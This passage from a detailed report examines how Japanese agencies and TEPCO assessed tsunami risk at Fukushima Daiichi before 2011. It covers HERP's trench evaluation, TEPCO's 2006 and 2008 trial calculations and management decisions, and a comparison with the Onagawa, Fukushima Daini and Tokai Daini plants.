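The committee wrote that the next such earthquake could happen anywhere along the zone. It had too few examples to conclude that these earthquakes happen only off Sanriku, and the plate boundary near the trench had the same structure throughout. Someone who thought the northern and southern parts of the trench behaved differently could reject this conclusion. The 1677 earthquake was also disputed, because some researchers placed it closer to land.

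An earthquake that occurs once in 530 years is about 19 times as frequent as the usual nuclear target of once in 10,000 years, and has about a 7% chance of occurring over 40 years. These figures are for the earthquake, not for a flood above any given height, but the chance was far too high for a plant owner to dismiss without calculating the tsunami it would cause.

The committee warned on the cover page that records of past earthquakes were insufficient, so the probabilities and magnitudes contained errors that users should bear in mind. It also thought the records probably missed earthquakes from before the seventeenth century.

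### Why the evaluation had little effect

The evaluation met resistance inside the government. *The giant tsunami that was forecast but left out of the damage estimates*, an article in the science magazine *Kagaku*, reports that the minister for disaster management raised the matter with the science minister, whose ministry ran HERP. A Cabinet Office official asked HERP to show how far its results could support "balanced" decisions. In September 2002 the committee agreed to grade its confidence in each evaluation, and in March 2003 it published the grades, giving the trench earthquake an A for size and a C for location.

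HERP grades its confidence as A (high), B (medium), C (somewhat low) or D (low). The grades describe the quality of the data, so a low grade on a probability means that the figure is uncertain, not that the earthquake is unlikely. For an A on location, large earthquakes must have recurred in nearly the same place. An earthquake type with three examples in 400 years, spread along 800 km, could not meet that standard. Rare earthquakes are therefore the least able to get a good grade for location, although they matter most to a nuclear plant.

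The Central Disaster Management Council, the Cabinet Office body that sets national disaster plans, received HERP's summary of the evaluation (2003) at an expert panel on 27 October 2003. The council based its plans on earthquakes that had recurred in the past and were likely to recur soon. The 1896 earthquake off Sanriku qualified, but an earthquake of the same kind off Fukushima did not, because none was on record there.

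The council adopted this rule because it had to plan evacuation routes and emergency supplies for a whole region with limited money. It made sense to prepare first for the most likely disasters, but that choice was not evidence of whether rarer ones were possible. The *Kagaku* article notes that HERP's evaluation was also designed for general disaster planning and dealt with the most probable earthquakes. It concludes that a nuclear plant needs a stricter assessment than the public does, since worse earthquakes than those in the evaluation are possible. TEPCO did the reverse when it relied on the disaster plans of the two prefectures, which had also left out the trench.

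In June 2011 the council dropped its rule. It wrote that planners should consider the largest earthquakes and tsunamis that could occur, using evidence such as tsunami deposits to identify them.

### Testing the empty record

The argument against the trench source rested on the claim that no such earthquake had ever happened off Fukushima. If such earthquakes occur there at random, on average once in *R* years, the chance of 400 years without one is e^(−400/*R*), or 67% if *R* is 1,000.

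The same formula shows how much a blank record should change a planner's mind. Suppose the planner starts by giving even odds to "this earthquake never happens here" and "it happens once in *R* years". By Bayes' rule, the probability of the second after 400 years with no such earthquake on record is e^(−400/*R*) / (1 + e^(−400/*R*)).

| Average interval | Chance of a blank 400-year record | Planner's probability that the earthquake can happen, after starting at 50% |
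|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 2% | 2% |
| 530 years (HERP's figure for 200 km of trench) | 47% | 32% |
| 1,000 years | 67% | 40% |
| 10,000 years | 96% | 49% |

Four centuries without a large earthquake are good evidence against one that happens about once a century. They lower the planner's belief in one that happens about once in a thousand years only from 50% to 40%, and they are almost no evidence against the ten-thousand-year events that a nuclear plant needs protection from.

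HERP's three earthquakes each broke about 200 km of an 800 km trench, so at least one quarter of the trench had none. If each earthquake struck a quarter at random, the chance that a particular quarter had none is (¾)³, or 42%. The *Kagaku* article similarly says that the middle of the trench probably just happened not to have one in the last 400 years.

These figures assume that earthquakes arrive at random. If large earthquakes instead recur regularly every thousand years, the chance of a 400-year period without one is 60%, which hardly changes the result. Regular recurrence would make a long gap more worrying, because strain builds up between earthquakes. Satellite measurements published in 2000 showed that strain was accumulating off Sendai. The rival to HERP's view was that the plates off Fukushima were weakly coupled, but 400 years without a recorded large earthquake could not establish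 that.

HERP relied on the same faulty argument elsewhere in its evaluation. It knew of no large earthquake off central Sanriku, so it judged the chance of one there to be quite low and did not calculate a probability. The second edition of the evaluation (2011) lists central Sanriku among the zones that ruptured on 11 March.

### How large an earthquake the trench could produce

The Jogan models and HERP's evaluation all put the earthquake's magnitude between 8.1 and 8.4. Seismologists had been debating whether the maximum magnitude for such a coast should be higher.

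In 1975 Ando published a study of the Nankai Trough, the trench off south-western Japan. He argued that large earthquakes along a trench vary in size, and that the last large one may be smaller than the largest possible. By the end of 2010 other papers had cited the study 369 times, so it is hard to believe that TEPCO's specialists had missed it. Synolakis and Kânoğlu base their case for a larger design earthquake partly on Ando's study.

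The theory of the largest earthquakes changed again after the magnitude 9 earthquake off Sumatra in December 2004. Seismologists had thought that such earthquakes needed young crust sinking quickly, which did not describe the sea floor off Sumatra well. Stein and Okal (2007) and McCaffrey (2008) then argued that magnitude 9 could occur at any subduction zone, where one plate sinks under another. Part of McCaffrey's argument was that instruments have recorded earthquakes for only about a century, while the largest ones may be many centuries apart at any one trench, so most trenches would have none on record even if all could produce them. The National Research Council found no sign that Japanese disaster planners had considered these papers.

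Older magnitude scales also underestimated the largest earthquakes. They are based on the height of particular waves on a seismogram, but very large earthquakes release their additional energy in slower waves that the scales do not capture. The body-wave scale starts to level off at around magnitude 6 and the surface-wave scale at around 8. Kanamori, the seismologist who introduced moment magnitude in 1977, found that the surface-wave scale would have put the 2011 earthquake at only 8.2.

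When TEPCO applied for its licence, nobody could have calculated the moment magnitude of 9.5 now given for the 1960 Chile earthquake, and experts expected no earthquake above about 8.5. The engineers of the 1960s therefore had an excuse that no longer held by 2002. HERP's tsunami magnitude avoided most of the problem with older magnitude scales, but the National Research Council notes that the government's 2005 earthquake hazard map did not use moment magnitude. The map gave a maximum of 7.7 to 8.0 off Fukushima and Miyagi, the prefecture around Sendai.

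### The dispute over hazard maps

The 2005 hazard map and its successors became the subject of a wider argument. Such maps show how likely strong shaking is in each place over a given period, and governments use them for building codes. HERP had identified the right area before the 2011 earthquake. It gave the zone near the trench off southern Sanriku, next to the one where the rupture began, a 70 to 80% chance of a large earthquake within 30 years. But it expected a magnitude of about 7.7, or 8.0 if that zone broke together with its neighbour, and treated the other zones as separate. The 2011 earthquake was magnitude 9.0 and released about 90 times as much energy as a magnitude 7.7 earthquake would have.

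In a 2012 paper, *Why earthquake hazard maps often fail and what to do about it*, Stein, Geller and Liu grouped this failure with the earthquakes in Wenchuan, China, in 2008 and in Haiti in 2010, which had also struck places that maps showed as relatively safe. They argued that the record of earthquakes is almost always too short to show where and how often large ones occur, so mapmakers have to choose key numbers based on their own preconceptions. They wanted mapmakers to state the uncertainty openly and test their maps against simple alternatives, such as a map with the same hazard everywhere in a region.

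Frankel, a US Geological Survey seismologist who had led work on the American maps, defended hazard mapping in a published comment in 2013, and Stein and his co-authors replied. In the maps' defence, a probabilistic map can include a rare event if its makers decide to put it in, as the American maps do for the north-west. The written record there also contains no great earthquake, but geologists had found sunken marshes and tsunami sand, and since 1996 the maps have allowed for a magnitude 9 earthquake on that coast.

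The example supports both sides, because it shows that the method can handle a blank record but that the result depends on a decision the mapmakers must make themselves. The second point matters more for Fukushima. The Japanese forecasters also had evidence from sand layers, and they kept a maximum magnitude of 8.0 after geologists had published an estimate of 8.3 for the Jogan earthquake.

Kagan and Jackson argued in their 2013 paper *Tohoku Earthquake: A Surprise?* that the earthquake should not have been a surprise. Subduction zones had produced four earthquakes of magnitude 9.0 or more in the previous century, and nothing exempted Japan. The plates also move at a known rate, and any of that movement that does not happen through gradual slip must happen in earthquakes. If the ordinary earthquakes at a trench add up to too little slip, larger ones must make up the difference.

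Their paper was written with hindsight, but Stein and Okal's and McCaffrey's were not. A general claim that magnitude 9 earthquakes are possible at every trench also does not establish how often to expect them at this one. The claim would have been enough for a deterministic design, but a probabilistic design needs a frequency, and the sand layers were the best source for it.

### What nobody forecast

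No Japanese body forecast a magnitude 9 earthquake off this coast before 2011. According to *Long-term evaluation of subduction zone earthquakes around the southern Kuril-Kamchatka Trench*, the official evaluations of 2000 to 2004 did not consider such earthquakes. HERP's secretariat admitted after the accident that its method could not have predicted the 2011 earthquake and needed an overhaul. An earthquake of magnitude 8.6, the highest published estimate for the Jogan earthquake, releases about a quarter of the energy of a magnitude 9.0.

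The evidence available before 2011 did not predict the magnitude 9 earthquake that happened, but it did include credible smaller earthquakes that could flood the site. TEPCO's own calculation of a tsunami of up to 15.7 metres used the trench source from HERP's evaluation, with a magnitude of about 8.2. Even if a magnitude 9 earthquake was unforeseeable, the design basis still had to account for these smaller ones.

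### The size of the Jogan earthquake after 2011

The 2011 tsunami let geologists compare a sand layer with a flood whose extent they knew. On the Sendai plain the water reached 4 to 5 km inland, about as far as the estimated limit of the Jogan flood of 869. But the coastline was about 1 km further inland in 869, and there is a gap between the edge of the sand and the edge of the water. After correcting for both, Sugawara and colleagues estimate that the Jogan flood reached 70 to 88% as far inland as the 2011 flood.

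AIST's final model of the Jogan earthquake, published in August 2010, had a magnitude of 8.4 and a fault 200 km long and 100 km wide. An earthquake of that magnitude releases only 10 to 13% of the energy of the 2011 earthquake, whose fault was about 500 km long and 200 km wide, with an average slip of 10 metres. AIST now thinks the real Jogan fault was larger, because a tsunami leaves sand over a smaller area than it floods.

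The full size of the Jogan earthquake is uncertain, because the flood on one plain depends mostly on the slip directly offshore. The length of coast the tsunami hit is a better guide to the length of the fault. If the earthquake had matched that of 2011, sand should also have settled on the Sanriku coast and in southern Fukushima. Researchers had found none there before 2011 and have since reported two possible sites on the Sanriku coast. Either the earthquake was smaller or the sand has not survived. The Association of Japanese Geographers notes that the Sanriku coast also has no known deposit from the 1611 tsunami, which certainly reached it. In 2014 Namegaya and Satake used the 2011 deposits to estimate how deep and fast water must be to leave sand, and raised the Jogan earthquake's minimum magnitude to 8.6.

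Estimates of how often such tsunamis occur have also changed. *Challenges of anticipating the 2011 Tohoku earthquake and tsunami using coastal geology* draws on 399 sites examined between 2004 and 2010 along 180 km of coast, and gives an interval of 500 to 800 years, shorter than the 2001 estimate. In November 2011, HERP raised its probability of a tsunami earthquake along the trench within 30 years from 20% to 30%, according to The Japan Times' *Tsunami probability raised to 30* (2011). HERP's *Long-term evaluation of seismic activity along the Japan Trench* (2019) includes very large earthquakes in the trench's past behaviour.

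Sawai, Namegaya and colleagues (2015) found another sand layer on the Sendai plain, above volcanic ash from 915, and matched it to a tsunami in 1454. The water reached at least 1 km inland, further than any tsunami of the last 200 years except the one in 2011. If the match is right, the gaps between the large tsunamis of 869, 1454 and 2011 were 585 and 557 years. The earthquake data in TEPCO's permit documents began in 1611, 157 years after the 1454 tsunami.

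## TEPCO's trial calculations of 2006 and 2008

Before TEPCO raised its estimate to 6.1 metres in February 2009, its engineers made three other tsunami calculations for Fukushima Daiichi that departed from the JSCE's standard procedure. The 2006 calculation estimated how often the sea would exceed a given height. The two from 2008 used the JSCE's method to calculate the wave but assumed different earthquakes, and both gave water levels several metres above the seawater pumps. TEPCO called them trial calculations and did not change the plant in response.

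### How a probabilistic assessment works

Where the JSCE method produces one height, a probabilistic assessment produces a hazard curve, which gives the annual frequency of exceedance for every height. Analysts build the curve as follows:

1. They list the sources that could send a tsunami to the site, such as stretches of the nearby trench, faults closer to land, and distant trenches like the one off Chile.
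2. They give each source a rate, the number of earthquakes of a given size it produces per year.
3. They simulate the tsunami from each source and estimate the chance that it exceeds a height *h* at the site. This is a chance and not a yes or no, because the same fault can slip in many ways and the simulation has errors of its own.
4. They multiply each source's rate by that chance, add up the results, and repeat this for many heights.

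If source 1 has rate ν₁ and chance P₁(*h*), and so on, the annual frequency of exceedance is:

λ(*h*) = ν₁P₁(*h*) + ν₂P₂(*h*) + …

Experts often disagree about the tsunami sources themselves, and more simulation cannot settle that. Analysts represent the disagreement with a logic tree, a diagram that forks wherever there are rival answers. They give each branch a weight, often after polling specialists, and the weights at each fork add up to 1. Each path through the tree has its own hazard curve, and the weighted average of these curves is the mean hazard curve.

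The JSCE began to develop such a method for tsunamis in fiscal year 2003. The Japanese government's investigation committee describes the tree in its final report, under *Items to be Considered in Terms of Prevention of Accidents*. The tree had a fork for the question that HERP's 2002 evaluation had raised, whether a tsunami earthquake could happen anywhere along the trench or only where one had happened before.

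An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on such a fork. Suppose earthquakes near the coast happen once in 400 years and one in a thousand of them floods the site above 10 metres, so that such floods have a frequency of one in 400,000 per year. Suppose also that a trench earthquake off Fukushima happens once in 530 years, HERP's figure for 200 km of trench, and that half of these flood the site above 10 metres. The trench earthquake is included only on the "anywhere" branch.

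| Weight on the "anywhere" branch | Mean frequency of a flood above 10 metres |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in 400,000 per year |
| 1% | 1 in 84,000 per year |
| 10% | 1 in 10,300 per year |
| 50% | 1 in 2,100 per year |
| 100% | 1 in 1,060 per year |

A planner who gives HERP's view a weight of only 10% still gets a mean frequency of about one in 10,000 per year, the usual target for a nuclear design event. A weight of 50% gives about five times that frequency. The mean also doesn't show how much the experts disagree. With a weight of 40% on "anywhere", the median curve is the one for the coastal earthquakes alone, while the mean frequency is about 150 times higher.

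### The 2006 trial

TEPCO tested the JSCE's prototype on Fukushima Daiichi. Toshiaki Sakai and colleagues presented the work in *Development of a Probabilistic Tsunami Hazard Analysis in Japan* at ICONE-14, an international nuclear engineering conference, in July 2006. According to the IAEA, the mean annual frequency of a tsunami above 10 metres was between one in 100,000 and one in a million, which is at most a 0.04% chance over 40 years.

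TEPCO did not treat this as the real frequency of such tsunamis. It describes the work as an experiment to improve a method that was still at the trial stage in March 2011. However, the government's committee reports that TEPCO also used the JSCE's probabilistic results to judge the risk at the plant. TEPCO estimated that a tsunami would exceed the design height about once in 10,000 years, and concluded that the risk was not high in terms of core damage frequency, the estimated chance per year that a reactor's fuel suffers severe damage.

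One in 10,000 matches the usual target for a design event, so TEPCO had some reason to be satisfied. But the chance of core damage also depends on what happens once the water exceeds the design height. A plant with dry, separate backups might survive most such floods. At Daiichi, a tsunami a few metres above the design height would probably have stopped the seawater pumps and most of the generators, so much of that one in 10,000 was a chance of core damage.

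The figure for 10 metres is also hard to reconcile with HERP's evaluation. If TEPCO had used HERP's rate of once in 530 years, the weight on the "anywhere" branch multiplied by the chance that such an earthquake causes a tsunami above 10 metres could not have been more than about 0.5%. TEPCO may have given the branch very little weight or used a much lower rate. Or the 10 metres may have been the height at the shoreline, where the simulated trench tsunamis may rarely have been that high. In that case the result did not show how often water would reach the reactor buildings, because a tsunami can climb several metres after it comes ashore.

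### The 2008 calculations

The seismic back-checks that NISA ordered in 2006 made TEPCO decide which tsunamis to design for. The company's Civil Engineering Survey Group, which handled tsunami assessment, feared that the government's review would stall if TEPCO had no answer to HERP's evaluation, so it asked specialists for advice. TEPCO reports that one specialist could not rule out a powerful earthquake at the trench off Fukushima and thought the back-check should include it, while another called the question difficult.

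HERP had given a magnitude of 8.2 and a zone, but not the source model that a simulation needs. TEPCO therefore took the model of the 1896 earthquake off Sanriku and moved it south along the trench until it faced Fukushima. That model had a magnitude of 8.3, which corresponds to about 40% more energy than HERP's 8.2. TEPCO chose it as the most severe case for the site.

For the other calculation, in December 2008, TEPCO used the two models of the Jogan earthquake in the draft paper it had received from Satake that October, with magnitudes of 8.4 and 8.3. The IAEA gives these results for Fukushima Daiichi, in metres above O.P.:

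| Place | Trench source | Jogan source |
|---|---|---|
| Shore at Unit 1 | 8.7 | 8.7 |
| Shore at Unit 2 | 9.3 | 8.7 |
| Shore at Unit 3 | 8.4 | 8.7 |
| Shore at Unit 4 | 8.4 | 8.7 |
| Shore at Unit 5 | 10.2 | 9.1 |
| Shore at Unit 6 | 10.2 | 9.2 |
| North of the site, ground at +13 m | 13.7 | No flooding |
| South of the site, ground at +10 m | 15.7 | No flooding |

With the trench source, the sea in front of Units 1 to 4 stayed below the +10 m ground. The table suggests that the water came onto the site from its ends and rose as it did so. At the southern end, where the ground is level with that at the four reactor buildings, the water stood 5.7 metres above the ground.

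The calculated 8.7-metre tsunami from the Jogan source would not have reached the buildings, but it would have covered the strip with the seawater pumps by about five metres. TEPCO had protected the pumps only against a tsunami of 5.7 metres. A wave just 15% or so higher than 8.7 metres would have reached the ground at the buildings, which was at +10 m. If that ground had dropped by 0.66 metres, as it did in 2011, a wave 7% higher would have been enough. A higher wave was plausible because the magnitude in Satake's model was a minimum.

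TEPCO's accident report gives tsunami heights of 7.8 to 8.9 metres for the Jogan source across its two Fukushima plants, while the IAEA, using later TEPCO material, gives up to 9.2 metres for Daiichi alone. The difference does not matter for the plant, because both estimates are far above the pumps and below the ground on which the reactor buildings stand.

New seabed and tide data moved the JSCE estimate by only 0.4 metres, but changing the earthquake raised it by about 3 metres in front of Units 1 to 4 and by 4 metres in front of Units 5 and 6. The southern part of the site went from dry to a water level of 15.7 metres. TEPCO told the IAEA that its 2002 calculation had allowed for water climbing the site, but that this had added little because the sea never reached the main ground in that calculation. The climb became important only once the sea was high enough to get onto that ground.

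### Comparison with the 2011 tsunami

The IAEA writes that the trial results differed little from what happened in 2011. This is true of the highest water levels on the site, where the trench calculation gave 15.7 metres and the flood marks around Units 1 to 4 were mostly between 11.5 and 15.5 metres. The agreement is weaker at the shore, where the calculated tsunami was at most 10.2 metres and the real one about 13. Photographs show the real wave coming over the +10 m seawall.

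The earthquakes were also very different. According to the government's committee, some researchers now regard the 2011 earthquake as a combination of two kinds, one near the trench like the 1896 earthquake and one closer to land like the Jogan earthquake. TEPCO had calculated a tsunami from each kind separately. Before 2011 no one in the field had expected the two to happen together.

TEPCO's other Fukushima plant, Daini, shows how much the tsunami's height depended on luck. For Daini, the trench source gave 7.2 to 8.2 metres at the shore and 15.5 metres on the southern part of the main ground, which is at +12 m. In 2011 the tsunami there was about 9 metres high, and the water climbed to 15 or 16 metres in a few places at the southern end. The calculation had correctly predicted where this would happen. The tsunami was 4 metres lower at Daini than at Daiichi, only 12 km away, because wave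 peaks from two parts of the fault arrived at Daiichi almost together and reinforced each other. The JSCE method did not account for this effect.

### What TEPCO decided

The Civil Engineering Survey Group presented the trench result on 10 June 2008 to Sakae Muto, the deputy head of TEPCO's nuclear division, and Masao Yoshida, who ran the group's department. Yoshida was in charge of Fukushima Daiichi during the accident. The managers asked for more detail on the hazard and on ways to reduce the flooding.

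At a second meeting, on 31 July, the group described an offshore breakwater that would cost several tens of billions of yen (some hundreds of millions of US dollars) and take about four years to build. The group had not checked whether it was feasible. Even if no wave could get over it, it would lower the water at the seawater pumps by only 1 to 2 metres, leaving more than 7 metres in front of Unit 2, too much for the pumps. A longer breakwater would greatly reduce the flooding of the main ground, and a seawall of several metres there could deal with the rest. The managers asked about waves reflected off the structure, and the group said these waves might make the tsunami worse for nearby towns.

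Muto and Yoshida decided not to build anything yet. They would ask the JSCE to work out how to treat earthquakes along the trench, act once there was a clear rule, and use the existing JSCE method until then. They reported this to Ichiro Takekuro, the head of the nuclear division. TEPCO's account of the two meetings mentions no other protective measures, such as watertight doors or batteries on higher ground.

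In October 2008 TEPCO asked specialists about the plan and, by its own account, met no strong objections. One of them, a HERP member, told the company that it had to respond to HERP's view, either by taking countermeasures or by finding positive evidence for ignoring it, perhaps from a survey of sand layers showing that no such tsunami had ever struck. Yoshida ordered a survey, mainly to learn more about the Jogan tsunami, and asked the JSCE to consider the Jogan source as well.

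The referral was slow. TEPCO explained the subject to the JSCE's tsunami subcommittee in February 2009, the formal request followed in June, and the subcommittee heard a more specific explanation in November. In August 2010 TEPCO set up an internal Tsunami Measures Working Group to study how to reduce the impact of a tsunami. TEPCO's *Background concerning the Evaluation of Safety of Wave Sources*, a chronology published after the accident, shows that both sources were still under consideration in March 2011.

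### TEPCO's reasons

TEPCO has explained the decision several times. Its main reasons were these:

- No earthquake of about magnitude 8 was on record at the trench off Fukushima. TEPCO put this down to weak coupling between the plates.
- HERP had given no source model, so the effect on tsunami height "cannot be determined immediately".
- The JSCE method was the agreed standard, other utilities used it, and TEPCO considered it conservative.
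- The government's Central Disaster Management Council and the two prefectures had left the trench off Fukushima out of their plans.
- The source of the Jogan tsunami was not settled, and TEPCO's own survey of sand layers did not fit Satake's model.
- Japanese scientists did not consider an earthquake above magnitude 9 credible at the Japan Trench.

Staff also told the company's investigators that they had thought the calculated heights unrealistic because the calculations used hypothetical conditions. Some feared that measures without outside recognition would delay the back-check. TEPCO has since described the trench result as a reference calculation based on a supposition.

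The government's committee interviewed several seismologists and found that opinion had been split over whether a magnitude 8 tsunami earthquake could happen anywhere along the trench. In 2008 TEPCO could not have cited a consensus for or against the trench source.

TEPCO attributed the missing earthquakes off Fukushima to weak coupling between the plates. At the time, that explanation applied to ordinary earthquakes but not clearly to tsunami earthquakes, the kind HERP had warned about. Kunihiko Shimazaki, a seismologist who thought tsunami earthquakes could happen anywhere along the trench, told the committee that they occur where the plates are weakly coupled. On that view, weak coupling off Fukushima was no reason to rule them out. He withdrew the theory after March 2011, when a large tsunami came from a part of the trench with strong coupling, and now regards the mechanism as unresolved.

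The lack of a source model made a precise estimate difficult, but TEPCO had already worked around this by borrowing the 1896 model. The remark about magnitude 9 is irrelevant to the trial results, because TEPCO calculated them for earthquakes of magnitude 8.3 and 8.4.

The other reasons amount to waiting for better knowledge, which is sensible when choosing a final design height but does not justify leaving the plant without extra protection in the meantime. The IAEA notes that TEPCO took no interim measures while it studied the results.

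### The meeting of 7 March 2011

TEPCO showed NISA its Jogan results in August and September 2009. By TEPCO's account, NISA replied that the back-check did not need to use the Jogan tsunami officially, although some mention of it would be desirable. TEPCO's account does not say that it gave NISA the trench results at that time.

The subject came up again because HERP was about to revise its long-term evaluation. The revision was due in April 2011 and would cover the Jogan tsunami. On 3 March, TEPCO and other utilities met officials of the science ministry, which ran HERP. TEPCO asked the ministry to avoid misunderstanding, since researchers had not settled the location or size of the tsunami's source, or whether such earthquakes had recurred in the same place. NISA asked to hear about the meeting, and TEPCO visited the agency on 7 March.

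Accounts of that visit differ. TEPCO writes that it gave NISA the results from both the Jogan source and the trench source. Kageyama's (2012) Associated Press article, *Japan planned review of tsunami risk, but too late*, describes the three-page briefing paper, which NISA had released in response to a public records request. The briefing paper contained three diagrams, one showing TEPCO's estimate by the JSCE method and two showing newer projections of up to about 10 metres. The article does not mention 15.7 metres.

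The two accounts are consistent if the paper gave levels at the shore. The Jogan source gave at most 9.2 metres at Daiichi, so the 10-metre figure must have come from the trench source, which gave 10.2. NISA therefore very probably saw both results four days before the accident. It is unclear whether anyone told the agency about the most important figure, 15.7 metres on the site. An official who heard "10 metres" could have concluded that the water would only just reach the main ground.

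Kageyama also reports that TEPCO promised to review tsunami preparations at all its plants by mid-April and to present a new assessment of Fukushima Daiichi by October. Masaru Kobayashi, who headed NISA's earthquake safety section, said he first saw the estimates at the meeting and asked for a speedy response. His statement is hard to reconcile with TEPCO's account of the 2009 briefings, unless he meant only the trench results.

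The briefing paper cited AIST research to support its claim that reassessing the tsunami risk would take two or three more years. Yuichi Namegaya, the researcher whose work it cited, told Kageyama that the extent of the risk needed more study but that the danger was already clear.

### Allowing for a wrong model

TEPCO had a probabilistic estimate that made a 10-metre tsunami look extremely rare, and two years later a deterministic one that made it look quite possible. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg offer a way to think about such conflicts in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), a paper on risks with very low estimated probabilities. They point out that a calculated risk is only the risk if the argument behind it is sound. Let *X* be the accident and *A* the statement that the argument is sound. Then:

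P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*)

Suppose analysts calculate a risk of 1 in 100,000 per year, but there is a 5% chance that their model is wrong, in which case the risk is 1 in 1,000 per year. The case where the model is right adds 0.95 × 0.00001, or 0.0000095, to the overall risk. The case where it is wrong adds 0.05 × 0.001, or 0.00005. The total is about 6 in 100,000 per year, six times the calculated risk, and 84% of it comes from the possibility that the model is wrong.

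Refining the calculation within the same model does little to reduce the total risk. If the analysts get 1 in 10 million instead of 1 in 100,000, the total falls only from 6 to 5 in 100,000. A calculated risk of one in a million, the low end of TEPCO's 2006 result, would account for half of the total only if the analysts were 99.9% sure of the model.

These inputs are invented, but a risk of 1 in 1,000 is plausible for Fukushima. HERP's rate gives about that if half of the trench earthquakes off Fukushima flood the main ground. A model can also overstate the risk, but an estimate of 1 in 100,000 can be too high by at most 1 in 100,000 and too low by much more, so allowing for error usually raises very small estimates.

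A logic tree averages over rival models, and for the models on the tree this is the same calculation as the formula. But the tree cannot give weight to a model that nobody proposed. The seismologists whom the government's committee interviewed had generally not expected a magnitude 9 earthquake at the Japan Trench, so a poll of such experts would probably have given it little or no weight. The second term of the formula has to cover that case too, and analysts cannot calculate that term. At best, they can judge it from how often similar models have failed.

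A deterministic estimate such as TEPCO's 6.1 metres can be wrong for the same reason, but it has no frequency for the formula to correct. The practical check is to repeat the calculation with a competing tsunami source and see how the water would affect the plant, as TEPCO did in 2008.

Engineers can reduce the second term by looking for evidence about whether the model is right, as TEPCO did with its boreholes and its request to the JSCE. They can also make the plant better able to survive a flood that the model leaves out, which lowers P(*X* | not *A*) even while the experts disagree.

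## Comparison with other nuclear plants hit by extreme events

The earthquake of 11 March 2011 shook five nuclear plants on Japan's north-eastern coast. The northernmost, Higashidori, had no fuel in its reactor and was undamaged. Within an hour, the same tsunami hit the other four plants, which had 14 reactors in total, but fuel melted only at Fukushima Daiichi. This is close to a natural experiment, in which an event outside anyone's control exposes similar subjects to the same conditions.

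### Four plants on one coast

The heights below are measured from O.P., except at Tokai Daini, where they are measured from mean sea level. The estimates are the operators' latest before the accident, not the figures in the licences.

| Plant | Estimated tsunami height | Height in 2011 | Main ground | Grid lines left | Emergency generators left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Onagawa | 13.6 m | about 13 m | 14.8 m | 1 of 5 | 6 of 8 |
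| Fukushima Daiichi | 6.1 m | about 13 m | 10 m (Units 1–4), 13 m (Units 5–6) | None | 1 of 13 |
| Fukushima Daini | 5.0 m | about 9 m | 12 m | 1 of 4 | 3 of 12 |
| Tokai Daini | 5.7 m | 5.4 m | 8 m | None | 2 of 3 |

Most of these figures come from Synolakis and Kânoğlu and the National Research Council. Synolakis and Kânoğlu write that only two of Onagawa's eight generators survived, but their table shows two lost, which fits the Council's account.

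At Onagawa and Tokai Daini, the tsunami stayed just below each operator's latest estimate of tsunami height, and the reactors shut down safely. It exceeded TEPCO's estimates by about 4 metres at Fukushima Daini and 7 metres at Fukushima Daiichi, yet Fukushima Daini's reactors also shut down safely.

### Onagawa

Tohoku Electric Power Company's Onagawa plant was the closest nuclear plant to the epicentre, about 80 km away. *Tsunami evaluation and countermeasures at Onagawa Nuclear Power Plant* (Sasagawa and Hirata, 2012), written by two of the company's civil engineering managers, gives the history. For the first unit, engineers searched old documents and interviewed people at a nearby beach. They estimated a tsunami of about 3 metres, almost the same as TEPCO's figure for Daiichi.

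The company set the height of the ground on expert advice rather than on that number. From 1968 it consulted a committee of nine experts in civil engineering, geophysics and other fields. They pointed out that the best-known tsunamis on this coast, those of 1896 and 1933, came from earthquakes further north, and that an earthquake to the south, like those of 869 or 1611, might send higher water to Onagawa. They had no way to calculate how high, but they advised that raising the ground would be effective and that about 15 metres was enough. Tohoku Electric built at 14.8 metres.

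Eco-Business' *Japanese nuclear plant survived tsunami, offers clues* attributes Onagawa's survival to a past executive who insisted on building much higher than others thought necessary. Other accounts name him as Yanosuke Hirai. Sasagawa and Hirata do not mention him, and they write that the company had already compared options and judged a height of about 15 metres most suitable before it called in the experts. Both accounts may be true. But if the company first preferred that height for other reasons, such as the cost of earthworks, Onagawa's survival owes less to foresight about tsunamis than the popular story suggests.

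Tohoku Electric kept revising its tsunami estimate for Onagawa as it added units. In the 1980s its staff looked for traces of the Jogan tsunami on the Sendai plain, about twenty years before TEPCO drilled its boreholes. They estimated that the water there was 2.5 to 3 metres high and reached 3 km inland, and concluded that the 1611 tsunami had been larger at Onagawa. TEPCO probably relied on their 1990 paper about this work when it set the Jogan tsunami aside in 1994. A simulation of the 1611 tsunami gave 9.1 metres, and Tohoku Electric protected the slope below the plant up to 9.7 metres. The JSCE method raised the estimate to 13.6 metres in 2002.

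The estimate had grown more than fourfold in 32 years, a larger error than the one TEPCO corrected between 1966 and 2009. This had little consequence for Tohoku Electric because every new figure was still below the plant's ground level.

On 11 March the tide gauge recorded about 13 metres. The earthquake had lowered the site by about a metre, leaving the main ground at 13.8 metres. Marks on the site ranged from 13.2 to 14.0 metres, which suggests there was almost no margin in places. Seawater entered a basement of the Unit 2 reactor building through the channel that feeds the seawater pumps. It submerged a heat exchanger and flooded cooling pumps, which stopped two generators.

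A quarter of an hour after the peak, the sea fell to about 6 metres below O.P. and left the intakes dry for several minutes. The designers had allowed for a retreating sea, so the channels held enough water to supply the pumps for about 40 minutes. The pumps stood in pits in the high ground, about 100 metres from the harbour, whereas Daiichi's stood by the shore.

The 2011 earthquake and tsunami also exceeded Onagawa's licensed limits. The Japan Times' *Onagawa plant safety inadequate* (2011) reported that shaking exceeded the design standards at nine points in the three reactor buildings, and that the tsunami far exceeded the level anticipated. The licence applications for Units 2 and 3 gave a tsunami height of 9.1 metres; the higher estimate of 13.6 metres came from an in-house study. An IAEA expert mission (2012) compared the shaking that equipment on each floor experienced with the values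 its designers had assumed, and gives examples where the shaking was 1.15 to 1.46 times the design value at particular frequencies of vibration. A short circuit in a switchgear panel started a fire and an oil tank toppled, but the reactors' cooling systems worked and all three units were in cold shutdown within half a day.

### Tokai Daini

Tokai Daini is a single-reactor plant about 100 km south of Daiichi. Its owner, the Japan Atomic Power Company, estimated in 2002 that a tsunami there could reach 4.9 metres. It later raised the estimate to 5.7 metres, using Ibaraki Prefecture's model, and finished a new 6.1-metre wall beside the seawater pumps on 9 March 2011. The tsunami came two days later and exceeded the 2002 estimate by half a metre.

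Some water still got into the pump area and disabled one generator's seawater pump, so that generator stopped. The water probably came in through a gap, since it stayed below the top of the wall. The other two generators powered the plant until grid power returned on 13 March, and the reactor reached cold shutdown two days later.

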